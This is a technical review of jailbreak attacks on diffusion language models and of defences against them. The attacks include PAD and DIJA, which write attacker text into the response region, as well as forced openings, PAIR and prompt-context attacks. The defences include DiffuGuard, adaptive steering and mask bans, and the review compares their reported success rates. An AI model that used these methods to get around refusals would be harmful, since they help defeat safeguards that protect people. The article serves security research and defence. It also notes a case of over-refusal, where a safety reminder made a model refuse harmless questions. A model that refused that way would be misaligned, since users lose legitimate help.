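| LLaDA-8B-Base | 0% | 34% | 50% | 90% |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 6% | 70% | 56% | 86% |
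| MMaDA-8B-Base | 58% | 88% | 74% | 91% |
| MMaDA-8B-MixCoT | 48% | 52% | 83% | 97% |

PAD's best set beat the forced opening on every model, by 16 points on LLaDA-8B-Instruct and by 45 on MMaDA-8B-MixCoT. But two of the four sets did worse than the forced opening on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, and three did worse on MMaDA-8B-Base. All four did better only on MMaDA-8B-MixCoT.

The comparison also favours PAD because it compares the best of four PAD wordings with a single, weak wording of the opening. In Struppek and colleagues' tests on six autoregressive models, openings that expressed generic agreement succeeded in 19.6% of cases on average. Agreement that named the subject of the request succeeded in 47.1%, and the best kind of opening in 73.7%. A better opening might have closed much of the gap on LLaDA.

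PAD's own results give a stronger reason for doubt. Its placement rule puts the $i$-th of $m$ connectors at position $(i-1)\lfloor L/m\rfloor$ of a response with $L$ positions, counting from zero. A single connector therefore goes at the start, so it is a forced opening with different words. That version succeeded in 87.1% of cases on LLaDA-8B-Instruct and 96.6% on MMaDA-8B-MixCoT, about as often as PAD with two connectors. On these two models, most of PAD's lead over the baseline seems to come from its wording rather than from spreading text across the response. On MMaDA-8B-Base a second connector did help, and Bach and colleagues got only useless fragments from a single connector on LLaDA, so the question remains open.

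Zhang and colleagues attribute the baseline's shortfall to the pattern in the model's confidence, in which a forced opening hides the refusal but leaves the model likely to stop early or return to refusing. The early ending probably comes from the padding used in fine-tuning. Refusals are short, so when the model predicts a refusal, it also predicts end-of-text tokens at most positions. If the whole response forms one block, decoding can commit some of this padding in the first steps, which leaves little room for an answer. An autoregressive model doesn't have this problem because it predicts the token at position 200 only after writing the 199 tokens before it.

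The effect of a forced opening does not always fade in diffusion models. Even the baseline opening raised the attack success rate on LLaDA-8B-Instruct by 64 points, and Li and colleagues measured a rise of 76.9 points from a similar opening. The idea that the model soon recovers fits MMaDA-8B-MixCoT much better, since the opening raised its rate by only four points.

### DIJA against a forced opening

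Jeung and colleagues compared forced openings with DIJA on HarmBench requests. They tested each model as released and again after further preference training that rewarded the safer of two responses.

| Model | Forced opening | DIJA | Forced opening, after training | DIJA, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 69.6% | 82.9% | 9.0% | 45.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 67.7% | 82.7% | 57.3% | 72.5% |
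| Dream-7B | 64.0% | 84.4% | 12.7% | 68.1% |

On the released models, DIJA leads by 13 to 20 points, but an attacker who could fix only the opening words would still succeed about two times in three.

In two of the models, the gap is much wider after extra training. Dream then resisted most forced openings, but DIJA still succeeded in 68.1% of cases. The training evidently taught Dream to recover from a bad start but not to refuse when the attacker's text also appeared later in the response. The same training had little effect on either attack against LLaDA-1.5. Where the gap does widen, testing only forced openings would make the model look far safer than it is.

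### Does diffusion make a model safer?

Some researchers claim nearly the opposite, that diffusion protects models against conventional jailbreaks, which change only the prompt. He et al., in a paper first titled *A Fragile Guardrail*, call this a "safety blessing". They first tested GCG, an attack that searches for extra prompt text to make a compliant opening likely. It succeeded in 16% of cases on LLaDA-1.5, compared with about 50% in another group's tests on Llama-3-8B, an autoregressive model of the same size.

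In LLaDA's early denoising steps, fragments of agreement appeared and were later replaced by a refusal. Standard decoding never changes a committed token, so these fragments were presumably tentative predictions that were masked again. An autoregressive model commits each token as it generates it, so it can't remove words of agreement once they appear.

To measure the effect, He and colleagues drew several responses from the model's predictions at each step and checked them for typical safety phrases. The share without any such phrase is their estimate of the distance from safety, $D_n$ after step $n$. Averaged over 100 requests, it fell as decoding went on. They then assumed that every step multiplies the distance by some factor $\alpha_n$ below one, or by less, which gives

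$$D_N \le D_0\,\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_N.$$

If the distance started at 0.8 and each of 32 steps cut it by 5%, for example, it would end at about 0.15.

The inequality follows from the assumption, but the evidence for the assumption is thin. A sample from an early step fills dozens of positions independently, which can break up a refusal phrase that later steps would complete. The measured distance could therefore fall partly because the text becomes more coherent. The argument also treats a jailbreak as a disturbance that later steps gradually remove, but the attacker's prompt stays in the model's context at every step.

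He and colleagues also tested three attacks that need only ordinary access to a chatbot, and all three did worse on diffusion models than on GPT-4o. Many of the failures were not refusals. On HarmBench, one of these attacks drew a response without a refusal phrase from LLaDA-8B-Instruct 65% of the time, but an evaluator judged only 8% of the responses harmful, compared with 22% for simply asking. A small model probably often fails to follow a long, elaborate prompt. GPT-4o is far more capable, so the comparison partly reflects ability. Autoregressive models of similar size and training would make a fairer comparison.

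Other groups' results make the protection look less dependable. The next table gives success rates on LLaDA-8B-Instruct for PAIR, an attack that uses a second model to repeatedly rewrite the request. Gan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* that most conventional jailbreaks transfer poorly to diffusion models, though results vary widely. Their HarmBench figures for direct requests match Wen and colleagues' exactly, so those rows probably don't come from a new test.

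| Source | Requests | PAIR's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | AdvBench | 0% |
| Gan and colleagues | JailbreakBench | 14% |
| He and colleagues | JailbreakBench | 18% |
| He and colleagues | HarmBench | 33% |
| Gan and colleagues | HarmBench | 43.6% |
| Jeung and colleagues | HarmBench | 77.5% |

Response length probably explains part of the range. Jeung and colleagues used 512 positions, while He and colleagues used 128. Jeung and colleagues also found that PAIR succeeds less often on LLaDA-1.5 when responses are shorter. In their tests, PAIR succeeded in only 11.0% of cases on Dream, another diffusion model. It succeeded far more often on LLaDA-1.5, which decodes in much the same way, so diffusion alone cannot be what protects Dream.

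### When the protection fails

He and colleagues also found that the protection fails when an attacker places the request inside a larger piece of text and asks the model to complete the whole. One older jailbreak, which combines such a context with rewording, succeeded in 63% of cases on LLaDA-8B-Instruct with JailbreakBench's requests. The success rate was 9% with the rewording alone and 86% with the context alone. The method also produced harmful output from Google's Gemini Diffusion in a small test.

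Under this attack, the measured distance from safety stayed high throughout decoding. He and colleagues estimated each $\alpha_n$ as the ratio of one step's distance to the previous step's, and found that the product of these ratios stayed close to one. But in that product everything cancels except the last distance divided by the first:

$$\frac{D_1}{D_0}\cdot\frac{D_2}{D_1}\cdots\frac{D_N}{D_{N-1}}=\frac{D_N}{D_0}.$$

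A value near one is therefore just another way of saying that the distance did not fall, and doesn't explain why. A plausible explanation is that completing the larger text and answering the request become the same task. A refusal would then leave the text unfinished, much as one fits badly among PAD's connectors.

The method can substitute for access to the response region only on some models. On JailbreakBench, it did slightly better than DIJA's 81% on LLaDA-8B-Instruct, but on Dream it reached 33%, while DIJA reached 90%.

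### Differences of kind and of degree

An attacker with full control of an autoregressive model's decoding can partly reproduce the effect of fixing text in the middle of a response. The attacker can stop the model after any token, insert some words and let it continue. Struppek and colleagues suggest studying such insertions made after the model has refused.

But the autoregressive model will have written everything before the insertion without knowing what was coming. Suppose the attacker plans to insert text $f$ at position 40. The model draws its first 39 tokens, $y_{<40}$, from $p(y_{<40}\mid x)$, exactly as it would for an ordinary request. To make them suit $f$, it would need to draw them from

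$$p(y_{<40}\mid x,f)\;\propto\;p(y_{<40}\mid x)\;p(f\mid x,y_{<40}).$$

The attacker could approximate this by generating many beginnings and favouring those that $f$ follows naturally. If the garden centre's assistant refused 99 times in 100, the attacker would need about a hundred attempts on average to get one beginning that led into a recipe. A diffusion model's predictions depend on $f$ from the first pass, so PAD and DIJA can weaken a refusal at positions before the attacker's text.

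The main difference in kind is that later text can influence earlier text in a diffusion model. Another is that the diffusion model predicts early where a response will end, though this matters less and can work against the attacker. Both kinds of model depend on whatever text comes first, and in both, safety training weakens once a harmful answer is under way. They differ in degree on these two points, and on the released models that difference is the 13 to 20 points by which DIJA beats a forced opening.

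## Who can write into the response of a deployed model?

PAD and DIJA work only if the attacker can choose $y^{(0)}$, the row from which decoding starts. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's parameters, gradients or prediction probabilities.

He and colleagues nevertheless class both attacks as white-box, a term for attacks that use a model's parameters or internal generation process. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit prompts and read the responses. The white-box label fits how researchers have run PAD and DIJA, on open models they fully control. But it covers two very different kinds of access, since a company could keep its model's parameters secret and still expose the model to DIJA by accepting requests that contain masks.

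In an ordinary chat service, the provider's software builds the row. It takes the customer's message $x$, adds any instructions from the provider, and appends a response region that contains only masks:

$$\big(\text{instructions},\; x,\; \mathrm{M},\mathrm{M},\dots,\mathrm{M}\big).$$

If a customer types the skeleton of a bread recipe into the garden centre's chat box, the skeleton becomes part of $x$ and does not enter the response region. DIJA's ablation suggests that this matters a lot, because the attacker's phrases worked no better than a direct request when they were no longer among masks.

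### Models that anyone can download

LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA have open weights, so anyone who downloads one of them can put whatever they like in the response region, and the developers cannot prevent it.

The same is true of DiffusionGemma, which can run on consumer hardware. According to O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, a compressed version fits within 18 gigabytes of memory on a high-end consumer graphics card. Because the model starts from noise tokens instead of masks, a rule that removes user-placed masks would have no effect. A host would have to restrict the starting text, which the hackathon participants changed in their attacks.

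An attacker with open weights can also use other methods, such as fine-tuning the model until it stops refusing. In-place prompting takes less compute because it needs no training, but it adds little to what a determined attacker could already do. It matters more when a business runs an open model behind its own service, where customers can't change the parameters but might be able to influence the row of tokens being denoised.

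Google's *DiffusionGemma the developer guide* describes several ways to set up such a service, including Google's cloud, NVIDIA's hosting software and a local server that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, which is built around a list of messages. According to Hugging Face's documentation, one component of the model reads the prompt and another refines the block of text being written. A customer's message would therefore enter as part of the prompt, and the customer could write into the response only if the host added a way to do so.

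### What Mercury's interfaces accept

Inception's Mercury models are the main commercial test of how much control a provider gives its users. The company released the newest, Mercury 3, on October 19, 2026. Inception Labs' *Diffusion at Scale* reports that the model is more than 40 times larger than the first Mercury and is available through the company's own API and three other platforms.

Inception Labs' *Reasoning effort levels* shows that Mercury 3, 2.5 and 2 share the same chat interface. The company's *Create a chat completion* lists the fields in a request to that interface, including the messages, maximum length and output format. None of the fields lets a user send masks or fix text at a chosen position in the response.

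The documentation leaves some questions open:

- It does not explain what happens if a user types the name of a special token into a message. A careful server would treat it as ordinary characters.
- Developers can include earlier assistant messages in a conversation, but the format does not specify whether the model would continue an unfinished one at the end. If it did, developers could force the opening words of a response.
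- A field for "extra parameters" passes further settings to the model, with no list of what they may be.

However, a developer can require the answer to follow a JSON schema, which specifies each field's name and value type. In strict mode, the output must match the schema exactly. The restaurant could use this to get its booking record without placing any masks.

A schema gives the developer some control over the words in the response, because the field names have to appear there. Inception does not explain how it enforces the schema. If the server writes the field names into the response before the first denoising step, they act as context for every value, much like the fixed text in DIJA. If the server only rejects tokens that would break the schema, the names might influence the values less. Either way, the developer has less freedom than if they could place arbitrary text and masks in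 the response.

Users can also watch the model refine its response. With a setting called "diffusing", the chat interface sends the full text at each intermediate step. Inception Labs' *Introducing the Inception API* shows that the company also offered this view with an early coding model. The view is read-only, so an attacker could use it to see whether a refusal appeared and then vanished, but not to change the text.

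### Infilling and editing as products

Inception sells infilling and editing through separate interfaces, both of which run Mercury Edit 2, a model for computer code. In Inception Labs' *Create a fill-in-the-middle completion*, the developer supplies the code before a gap and, optionally, the code after it, and the model fills the gap. For example, given the start of a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers and a later line that prints one, it supplies the missing calculation. The request format allows only one gap and has no field for masks.

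Inception Labs' *Create a code edit completion* describes the editing interface, where the developer sends a file with one region marked for editing and the model returns a new version of that region. Inception Labs recommends starting with a region of 10 to 15 lines. The model can change the text inside the region, while the rest of the file is context and stays as it was.

| System | Masks or fixed text anywhere in the response | Filling a gap | Editing a passage | Intermediate states |
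|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, Dream or MMaDA on the user's machine | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DiffusionGemma on the user's machine | fixed text, but the model has no masks | yes | yes | yes |
| Mercury chat | no documented field | no separate function | only by request in a message | yes |
| Mercury Edit 2, fill-in-the-middle | no documented field | one gap in code | no | no documented option |
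| Mercury Edit 2, editing | no documented field | no separate function | one marked region of code | no |

Fill-in-the-middle is the closest to in-place prompting of the interfaces Inception documents, because the user controls the text on both sides of the gap. But it accepts only one gap and runs a model meant for code. The reference pages for all three interfaces list a content filter among the reasons a response can end, but don't describe what it catches. The tests of PAD and DIJA described so far used open models, so they don't show how Mercury would respond to a similar arrangement.

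Less is known about Gemini Diffusion. Google's *Gemini Diffusion is our new experimental research model* (2025) announced a demo with a waiting list, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Diffusion* describes it as an experimental demo. Simon Willison, a software developer who tried it, wrote in June 2026 that Google had announced nothing further about it. He and colleagues found no public API when they tested the model, so no published request format showed whether a user could place masks.

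### Refusing masks, and what that costs

The simplest defence is for the provider to reject requests that contain masks, or strip the masks out, and always start from a response region the user hasn't touched. This blocks PAD and DIJA as published, needs no new training and doesn't slow the model down.

The provider has to apply the rule to the whole request. Wen and colleagues point out that users can insert masks into an instruction as well as a response, and a decoding procedure that fills every mask in the row would fill those too. Once the masks are gone, the attacker probably gains little if the server moves the remaining text into the prompt. If the server leaves that text at the start of the response, it becomes a forced opening, which often works on the released models.

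If a provider bans masks, users lose much of the form-filling and editing that make diffusion models attractive. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag promote DiffusionGemma for in-line editing and for filling gaps in code, and Inception has built two products around these abilities. A provider can avoid much of this loss by building narrower interfaces for particular tasks, as Inception has.

Limiting the number of masked spans might keep some of the benefit. Wen and colleagues tested this by giving DIJA 50 masked tokens in total and varying the number of spans. An evaluator judged 55.5% of the attacks successful with three spans and 31.5% with one.

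The first figure matches DIJA's main result for LLaDA-8B-Instruct on HarmBench, where direct requests succeeded 17.7% of the time. If the span test used the same model and requests, the limit removed a little under two thirds of the attack's gain in success rate over direct requests. The reduction is substantial, but the attack still succeeded almost one time in three, which is a serious problem.

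The limit would also hinder ordinary uses. The restaurant's booking record has three values to fill in, so it needs three spans. The restaurant could fill one value per request, but an attacker could do the same. To prevent that, the service would have to recognise that separate requests belonged to one document.

Limiting the length of each gap might suit forms better. Wen and colleagues also tested DIJA with the same number of masks in every gap, and it had limited success on all four models when each gap held about ten. Ten tokens are enough for a name or a day of the week but not for a rewritten paragraph. Short gaps probably weaken the attack partly because they leave little room for a detailed harmful answer. The test did not include an attacker who redesigns the fixed text to suit the limit.

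A business that builds on a diffusion model can let users write into the response even if the provider has prevented this. Suppose the garden centre runs an open diffusion model and lets customers upload their own forms for it to complete. The customer then writes the fixed text in the response, even though the page has no visible way to place a mask. The garden centre could avoid this by writing the forms itself and accepting customers' text only in the request.

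### Prefilling on hosted autoregressive models

Providers of autoregressive models face a similar choice about prefilling, which lets developers write the first words of a model's answer. Anthropic allowed this through its API for years and recommended it for getting output in a particular format. With Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic stopped accepting requests that end with a partly written answer, and its developer documentation suggested structured outputs as one replacement. Such rules can change from one model to the next, so this example shows only that a major provider was willing to withdraw the feature.

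Users lose less when a provider removes prefilling than when it removes infilling. A developer who prefills an answer usually wants a particular format or tone, and a schema or an instruction can often achieve the same result. An editor who wants a new sentence between two fixed ones needs the model to consider the text on both sides. The provider can ask the model to do this through the prompt, as with an autoregressive model, but then can't guarantee that the surrounding text will stay unchanged.

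### Attacks through the ordinary prompt

Preventing users from writing into the response region doesn't stop attacks that use only the prompt. In February 2026, He and colleagues reported getting unsafe output from Gemini Diffusion for 5 of 10 JailbreakBench requests without writing into the response region. Their method asks the model to complete a larger text that contains the request.

They ran the tests by hand with limited access and call the result preliminary. With only ten requests, a 50% success rate is compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 81%. The tests show that the attack can work on a commercial developer's diffusion model, but they are too few to establish how often.

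Closing the response region would protect some models more than others. On JailbreakBench, the same method did far worse than DIJA against Dream but slightly better against LLaDA-8B-Instruct, so an attacker targeting LLaDA-8B-Instruct would lose nothing by switching to the prompt.

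## How well do defences that change the decoding work?

A provider that wants to keep offering infilling and editing can leave the response region open and try to stop harmful answers in other ways. Several groups have proposed defences that need no retraining and instead add an instruction, screen the input, or change how the model selects and revises its tokens. The simplest of these come from work on autoregressive models.

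### Safety reminders and perplexity filters

A safety reminder is a fixed instruction that the provider puts before the user's text, telling the model to decline harmful requests. A perplexity filter blocks a request if a second language model assigns its text too low a probability. Such filters work well against GCG, which appends near-gibberish to the prompt. Li and colleagues found that one filter cut GCG's success rate on MMaDA from 27.4% to zero.

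They also ran both defences against PAD and DIJA, using AdvBench's requests:

| Model | Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | Safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | PAD | 93.65% | 85.96% | 30.58% |
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | DIJA | 98.65% | 90.19% | 97.50% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | PAD | 87.69% | 74.42% | 15.00% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | DIJA | 97.88% | 83.85% | 97.31% |
| Dream-7B | PAD | 99.23% | 94.04% | 98.65% |
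| Dream-7B | DIJA | 99.23% | 91.92% | 97.69% |

On the two LLaDA models, the reminder stopped most PAD attacks but almost no DIJA attacks. Bayes' rule suggests this is because a reminder makes the model more likely to refuse at the outset but doesn't remove the attacker's text. In the garden centre example, an assistant that refused 99% of the time still had about a 50% chance of complying once a numbered step was in place. DIJA's text fits a refusal even less well. If it were 10,000 times as common in compliant answers as in refusals, the same assistant would have about a 99% chance of complying.

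This doesn't explain the result for Dream, where the reminder hardly affected PAD either. *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) found that PAD did fall on Dream, from 39.4% to 17.2%. Its results for LLaDA agree with the table, with PAD falling from 67.2% to 30.6% and DIJA only from 97.1% to 94.9%. Gan and colleagues tried a reminder against their own newer in-place attack. The attack still succeeded in 69.5% to 72.0% of cases on HarmBench, and on JailbreakBench it did better with the reminder than without it.

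Reminders can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Researchers measure this with XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound unsafe, such as how to kill time at an airport. According to *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, a reminder raised LLaDA's refusals from 11.5% to 84.6%. Hazimeh and colleagues measured a much smaller rise, from 12.2% to 20.6%. They used a different judge, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

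The evidence on perplexity filters conflicts too. In *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026) found that a filter cut DIJA's success rate on LLaDA from 59.5% to 12.2%, but PAD's only from 45.6% to 41.3%. The outcome probably depends on the threshold and on how the second model treats masks, which are not ordinary words. A provider could easily set the threshold so low that almost any input with masks exceeds it. The filter would then reject the restaurant's booking form along with DIJA, which amounts to banning masks at the interface. Someone would have to run a filter on harmless forms to find out whether it recognises attacks or only masks.

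### DiffuGuard's random term

Li and colleagues published DiffuGuard, the first decoding defence aimed at these attacks, in September 2025. Its two parts follow from their findings that selecting tokens by confidence can discard a refusal and that early tokens shape the rest of the response.

The first part adds chance to the choice of which tokens to commit. Ordinary decoding ranks the candidates by confidence, $c_i$. DiffuGuard ranks them by

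$$(1-\alpha_n)\,c_i+\alpha_n R_i,\qquad \alpha_n=\alpha_0\left(1-\frac{n-1}{N-1}\right),$$

where $R_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $n$ is the current step and $N$ is the total number of steps. The weight $\alpha_n$ shrinks as decoding proceeds. With a starting weight of 0.3 and 64 steps, it is 0.3 at step 1, about 0.15 at step 32 and 0 at step 64.

Suppose again that the garden centre's assistant predicts "Sorry" with a confidence of 0.41 and "flour" with 0.58, and has to commit one of them. The ordinary rule always picks "flour". In DiffuGuard's first step, "Sorry" starts with a score of 0.287 and "flour" with 0.406, and a separate random amount of up to 0.3 is added to each. "Sorry" then scores higher about 18% of the time. At step 32, with the same confidences, it would do so only about once in 700 attempts.

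The weight shrinks because randomness lowers the quality of the text. LLaDA solved 74.68% of GSM8K problems with ordinary selection, 67.55% with a constant weight of 0.3, and 71.65% with the shrinking weight.

### Audit and repair

DiffuGuard's second part tries to detect that someone has added text to a request, and then rewrites the response. It uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each position before it turns them into word probabilities. The procedure has five steps:

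1. Run the model once on the user's request alone and average its hidden states over all positions. Call the result $h_{\text{request}}$.
2. Do the same in the first decoding step for the full input, including the added text. Call this average $h_{\text{full}}$.
3. Calculate how far the two differ in direction.
4. If the difference reaches a threshold, wait until the first block is complete and then return a random 90% of its tokens to the mask.
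5. Let the model fill these positions again in eight extra steps, without allowing any position to take the token it held before.

The measure in the third step is the cosine distance, which Li and colleagues call "Safety Divergence":

$$\mathrm{SD}=1-\frac{h_{\text{request}}\cdot h_{\text{full}}}{\lVert h_{\text{request}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{full}}\rVert}.$$

It is 0 when the two averages point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The threshold of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees.

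For the garden centre's assistant, the bare question about bread should produce a state associated with refusing. Adding "For the dough, combine" and the other phrases moves the state towards one associated with recipes. If the distance exceeds 0.1, DiffuGuard erases most of the finished recipe. The model then can't put "flour" back in the same position, but it could put it one position further along.

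The audit takes both averages from passes made before the model has committed any token, so the distance measures only how much the added text changed the model's state. Despite its name, the audit doesn't examine what the model has written, and a harmless response and a harmful one would get the same score if they started from the same row.

DiffuGuard repairs only the first block, on the theory that later blocks will be safe if the first one is. In the main experiments on LLaDA, the response was a single block of 128 tokens, so the repair covered all of it. With blocks of 32 tokens, the repair would cover only the first quarter of the response and leave the attacker's text in the rest.

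### Which part does the work?

Li and colleagues tested each part separately. The table gives attack success rates without the safety reminder.

| Version | LLaDA, PAD | LLaDA, DIJA | Dream, PAD | Dream, DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.65% | 98.65% | 99.23% | 99.23% |
| Random term only | 90.00% | 98.08% | 98.08% | 80.19% |
| Audit and repair only | 63.08% | 51.92% | 34.62% | 8.08% |
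| Both | 59.62% | 51.92% | 34.04% | 7.71% |

Like fully random selection, the random term barely affects either attack on LLaDA. It is more useful against the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, where it lowered the success rate from 23.95% to 21.00%. A starting weight of 0.9 lowered the rate to 13.35%, but accuracy on GSM8K fell to 67.25%.

Across four models and six kinds of attack, DiffuGuard alone cut the average attack success rate from 47.9% to 27.8%. The 14.7% reported in the paper's abstract is for DiffuGuard combined with the safety reminder. The reminder alone cut the average to 33.1%.

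These averages also include attacks that hardly work on undefended models, such as GCG, which scored zero on three of the four. For PAD and DIJA together, the average was 96.8% without a defence, 46.6% with DiffuGuard and 27.9% with DiffuGuard and the reminder. But on Dream, adding the reminder to DiffuGuard raised PAD's success rate from 31.15% to 37.31%.

### Does the repair work by erasing the attacker's text?

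DiffuGuard's repair works much better when it erases more of the block. On LLaDA, PAD succeeded in 88.08% of cases when DiffuGuard remasked 75% of the tokens and in 30.77% when it remasked 95%. A possible explanation is that the repair works mainly by deleting the attacker's words, and that a single surviving connector is often enough to sustain the attack.

A rough calculation gives the same pattern. If the attacker has fixed nine tokens and each has a 75% chance of being remasked, the chance that all nine are remasked is $0.75^9$, or about 8%.

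| Share of the block remasked | Chance that nine fixed tokens all disappear | PAD attacks that failed on LLaDA |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8% | 12% |
| 85% | 23% | 21% |
| 90% | 39% | 40% |
| 95% | 63% | 69% |

The figure of nine is a guess that happens to fit, so the close match is weak evidence. But the rise is about as steep as one would expect if all of the attacker's text has to be removed.

In *The Tokens Strike Back*, Yusuf, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more directly on Dream. They compared a repair that could overwrite the attacker's text with one that could change only positions that had started as masks. Measured with the HarmBench evaluator, DIJA's success rate fell from 82.0% to 33.3% with the first version but only to 69.3% with the second. PAD's fell from 51.7% to 12.0% with the first and 49.0% with the second. Most of the benefit seems to come from removing the attacker's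 words, although the comparison is imperfect because the two versions also used different audit thresholds.

The benefit may also be smaller than 33.3% suggests. Llama Guard judged 84.0% of the repaired DIJA responses unsafe, slightly more than the 80.7% without any defence. The perplexity of the responses rose from 11.4 to 537, which suggests that many were barely readable. Both judges scored the same complete responses, so they may disagree because the repaired text contained enough dangerous words for Llama Guard to flag it but made too little sense for the HarmBench evaluator to count it as an answer.

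Erasing fixed text causes problems for ordinary users too. The restaurant puts its field names into the response because decoding is supposed to preserve them. If the repair ran on the booking form, it would delete most of the field names and prevent the model from writing them back in the same places.

### Would a harmless form set off the audit?

To calculate the distance, the server has to identify where the request ends and the added text begins. Li and colleagues knew the boundary in their experiments because they built every attack from a known request. Their algorithm includes a step to separate the two but doesn't specify how to do it.

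A server can easily separate the request from the response skeleton if users send them in different fields. This is harder if both arrive as one string, as in DIJA. An attacker could also state part of the request in the skeleton. If the customer wrote only "Please complete this" and mentioned bread only in the fixed text, the model could not determine from the request alone what it was supposed to refuse.

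False alarms are the more practical worry, because any substantial form changes the model's state, whatever its subject. Li and colleagues found no significant effect on 500 harmless requests written by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. But those requests had no added text, so they didn't test whether the audit can tell a booking form from an attack. A provider would need to know the false-alarm rate on harmless forms before using DiffuGuard in a product built around infilling.

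Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but also weaken the defence. DIJA succeeded in 55.96% of cases on LLaDA at a threshold of 0.2, and in 96.15% at 0.3. The distance for most DIJA attacks on that model therefore seems to lie between 0.2 and 0.3, so a threshold low enough to catch them would probably also flag harmless forms that change the state about as much.

### Attacks that know about the audit

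An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Li and colleagues tried three variations on PAD. The first made five attempts per request with different amounts of randomness in the choice of words. The second searched for extra text that lowered the distance, using gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would alter the model's internal state. The third used another language model to rewrite the attack repeatedly to lower the distance. The defended figures below are for DiffuGuard with the safety reminder.

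| Attack | LLaDA, no defence | LLaDA, defended | Dream, no defence | Dream, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PAD | 93.65% | 24.42% | 99.23% | 37.31% |
| Five attempts | 98.85% | 35.96% | 100% | 40.38% |
| Gradient search | 88.27% | 44.42% | 95.96% | 65.96% |
| Repeated rewriting | 98.84% | 65.58% | 98.27% | 84.62% |

Against the strongest attack, repeated rewriting, DiffuGuard stopped about a third of the attempts on LLaDA that would otherwise have succeeded, and about one in seven on Dream. Li and colleagues conclude that the defence "maintains robust defensive capabilities", which is hard to accept for this attack.

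A provider can keep the distance secret, which would make the rewriting harder. But the models in these tests are open, so an attacker could calculate the distance on a private copy and use the finished attack elsewhere. The results also don't set an upper limit on attack success, because none of the three attacks tried to confuse how the defence separates the request from the added text, and Li and colleagues did not run adaptive versions of DIJA.

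### DiffuGuard in other hands

Three other groups have compared DiffuGuard with defences of their own. Each cell gives the attack success rate without DiffuGuard, then with it. None of these tests used the safety reminder.

| Source | LLaDA, DIJA | LLaDA, PAD | Dream, DIJA | Dream, PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 98.65% → 51.92% | 93.65% → 59.62% | 99.23% → 6.94% | 99.23% → 31.15% |
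| Yusuf and colleagues, May 2026 | 59.5% → 51.7% | 45.6% → 46.4% | 61.7% → 6.4% | 15.4% → 17.4% |
| *Adaptive Steering and Remasking*, on JailbreakBench | 85.5% → 76.5% | not tested | 35.8% → 56.7% | not tested |
| Hazimeh and colleagues | 97.14% → 94.29% | 67.22% → 70.00% | 94.29% → 90.29% | 39.44% → 0.00% |

On LLaDA, none of the three found a benefit close to the original. Block length may explain part of the difference. The tests in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking* used 32-token blocks in a 128-token response, so the repair couldn't reach three quarters of the attacker's text.

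The results for Dream are inconsistent. The 0.00% for PAD should be read with caution because Hazimeh and colleagues excluded unusable responses from their success rates, and DiffuGuard seems to produce many of these on Dream. In *Adaptive Steering and Remasking*, 90.5% of Dream's responses to DIJA were empty or garbled with DiffuGuard, compared with 2.5% without it.

The same paper reports that DiffuGuard cut LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K from 82.5% to 12.7%, whereas Li and colleagues measured a loss of three points. The audit may have flagged ordinary maths questions. The repair would then have replaced most of the first block with the model's second choices, which could easily ruin the arithmetic. A mistake in adapting the code to new settings is just as likely to explain the drop. Either way, DiffuGuard may not work elsewhere with its published settings.

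### Adaptive steering and remasking

*Adaptive Steering and Remasking*, from May 2026, proposes a different way to steer a response and decide when to rewrite it. Like DiffuGuard, it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It relies on a consistent difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless text, which researchers can treat as a direction.

The method uses two such directions. For the gating direction, $v_{\text{gate}}$, the developers gave the model harmful and harmless requests, each followed by a row of masks, and subtracted one group's average hidden state from the other's. For the steering direction, $v_{\text{steer}}$, they compared a refusal with a compliant answer to the same request. They masked 30% to 80% of each response and used only the hidden states at the masked positions, so that the direction would suit partly written text.

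At each denoising step $t$, the method averages the hidden states of the tokens already in the response and measures how far this average, $\bar h_t$, extends along the gating direction. It then sets a gate between 0 and 1:

$$g_t=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\bar h_t\cdot v_{\text{gate}}-\tau}{\delta},\,0,\,1\right).$$

The "clip" function changes values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. The threshold $\tau$ was 7.0 for LLaDA. If the width $\delta$ were 2, a score of 6.5 would give a gate of 0, a score of 8 would give 0.5, and any score above 9 would give 1.

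The method then changes the hidden state $h_j$ at every position $j$ that is still masked:

$$h_j\leftarrow h_j+g_t\,\alpha\,r\,v_{\text{steer}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall strength and $r$ adjusts the scale. A response about tomatoes would pass through almost unchanged. If the response began to look harmful, the push towards refusal would grow, and it would weaken again if the response became safer.

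Steering can't alter tokens that are already in place, so the method adds a detector. When the first block of 32 tokens is complete, a small classifier estimates from the block's average hidden state whether the response is unsafe. If it flags the response, the method remasks the whole block and 80% of the prompt, and the model fills in everything again under steering. Unlike DiffuGuard's audit, this check considers what the model has written, and the server doesn't have to separate the request from the added text.

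Remasking the prompt is unusual, and it means the model may answer a question it has largely invented. If only "How" and "bread" were left of the customer's request, the assistant might reconstruct a question about growing wheat. A judge would count an answer to that question as a successful defence, even though the assistant had not refused the request.

### How much does it help?

The success rates for DIJA below are averages from two judges, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-20b.

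| Model | JailbreakBench | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B-Instruct | 85.5% → 63.4% | 86.4% → 64.1% | 89.0% → 70.1% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 74.2% → 71.9% | 85.9% → 69.5% | 89.2% → 77.7% |
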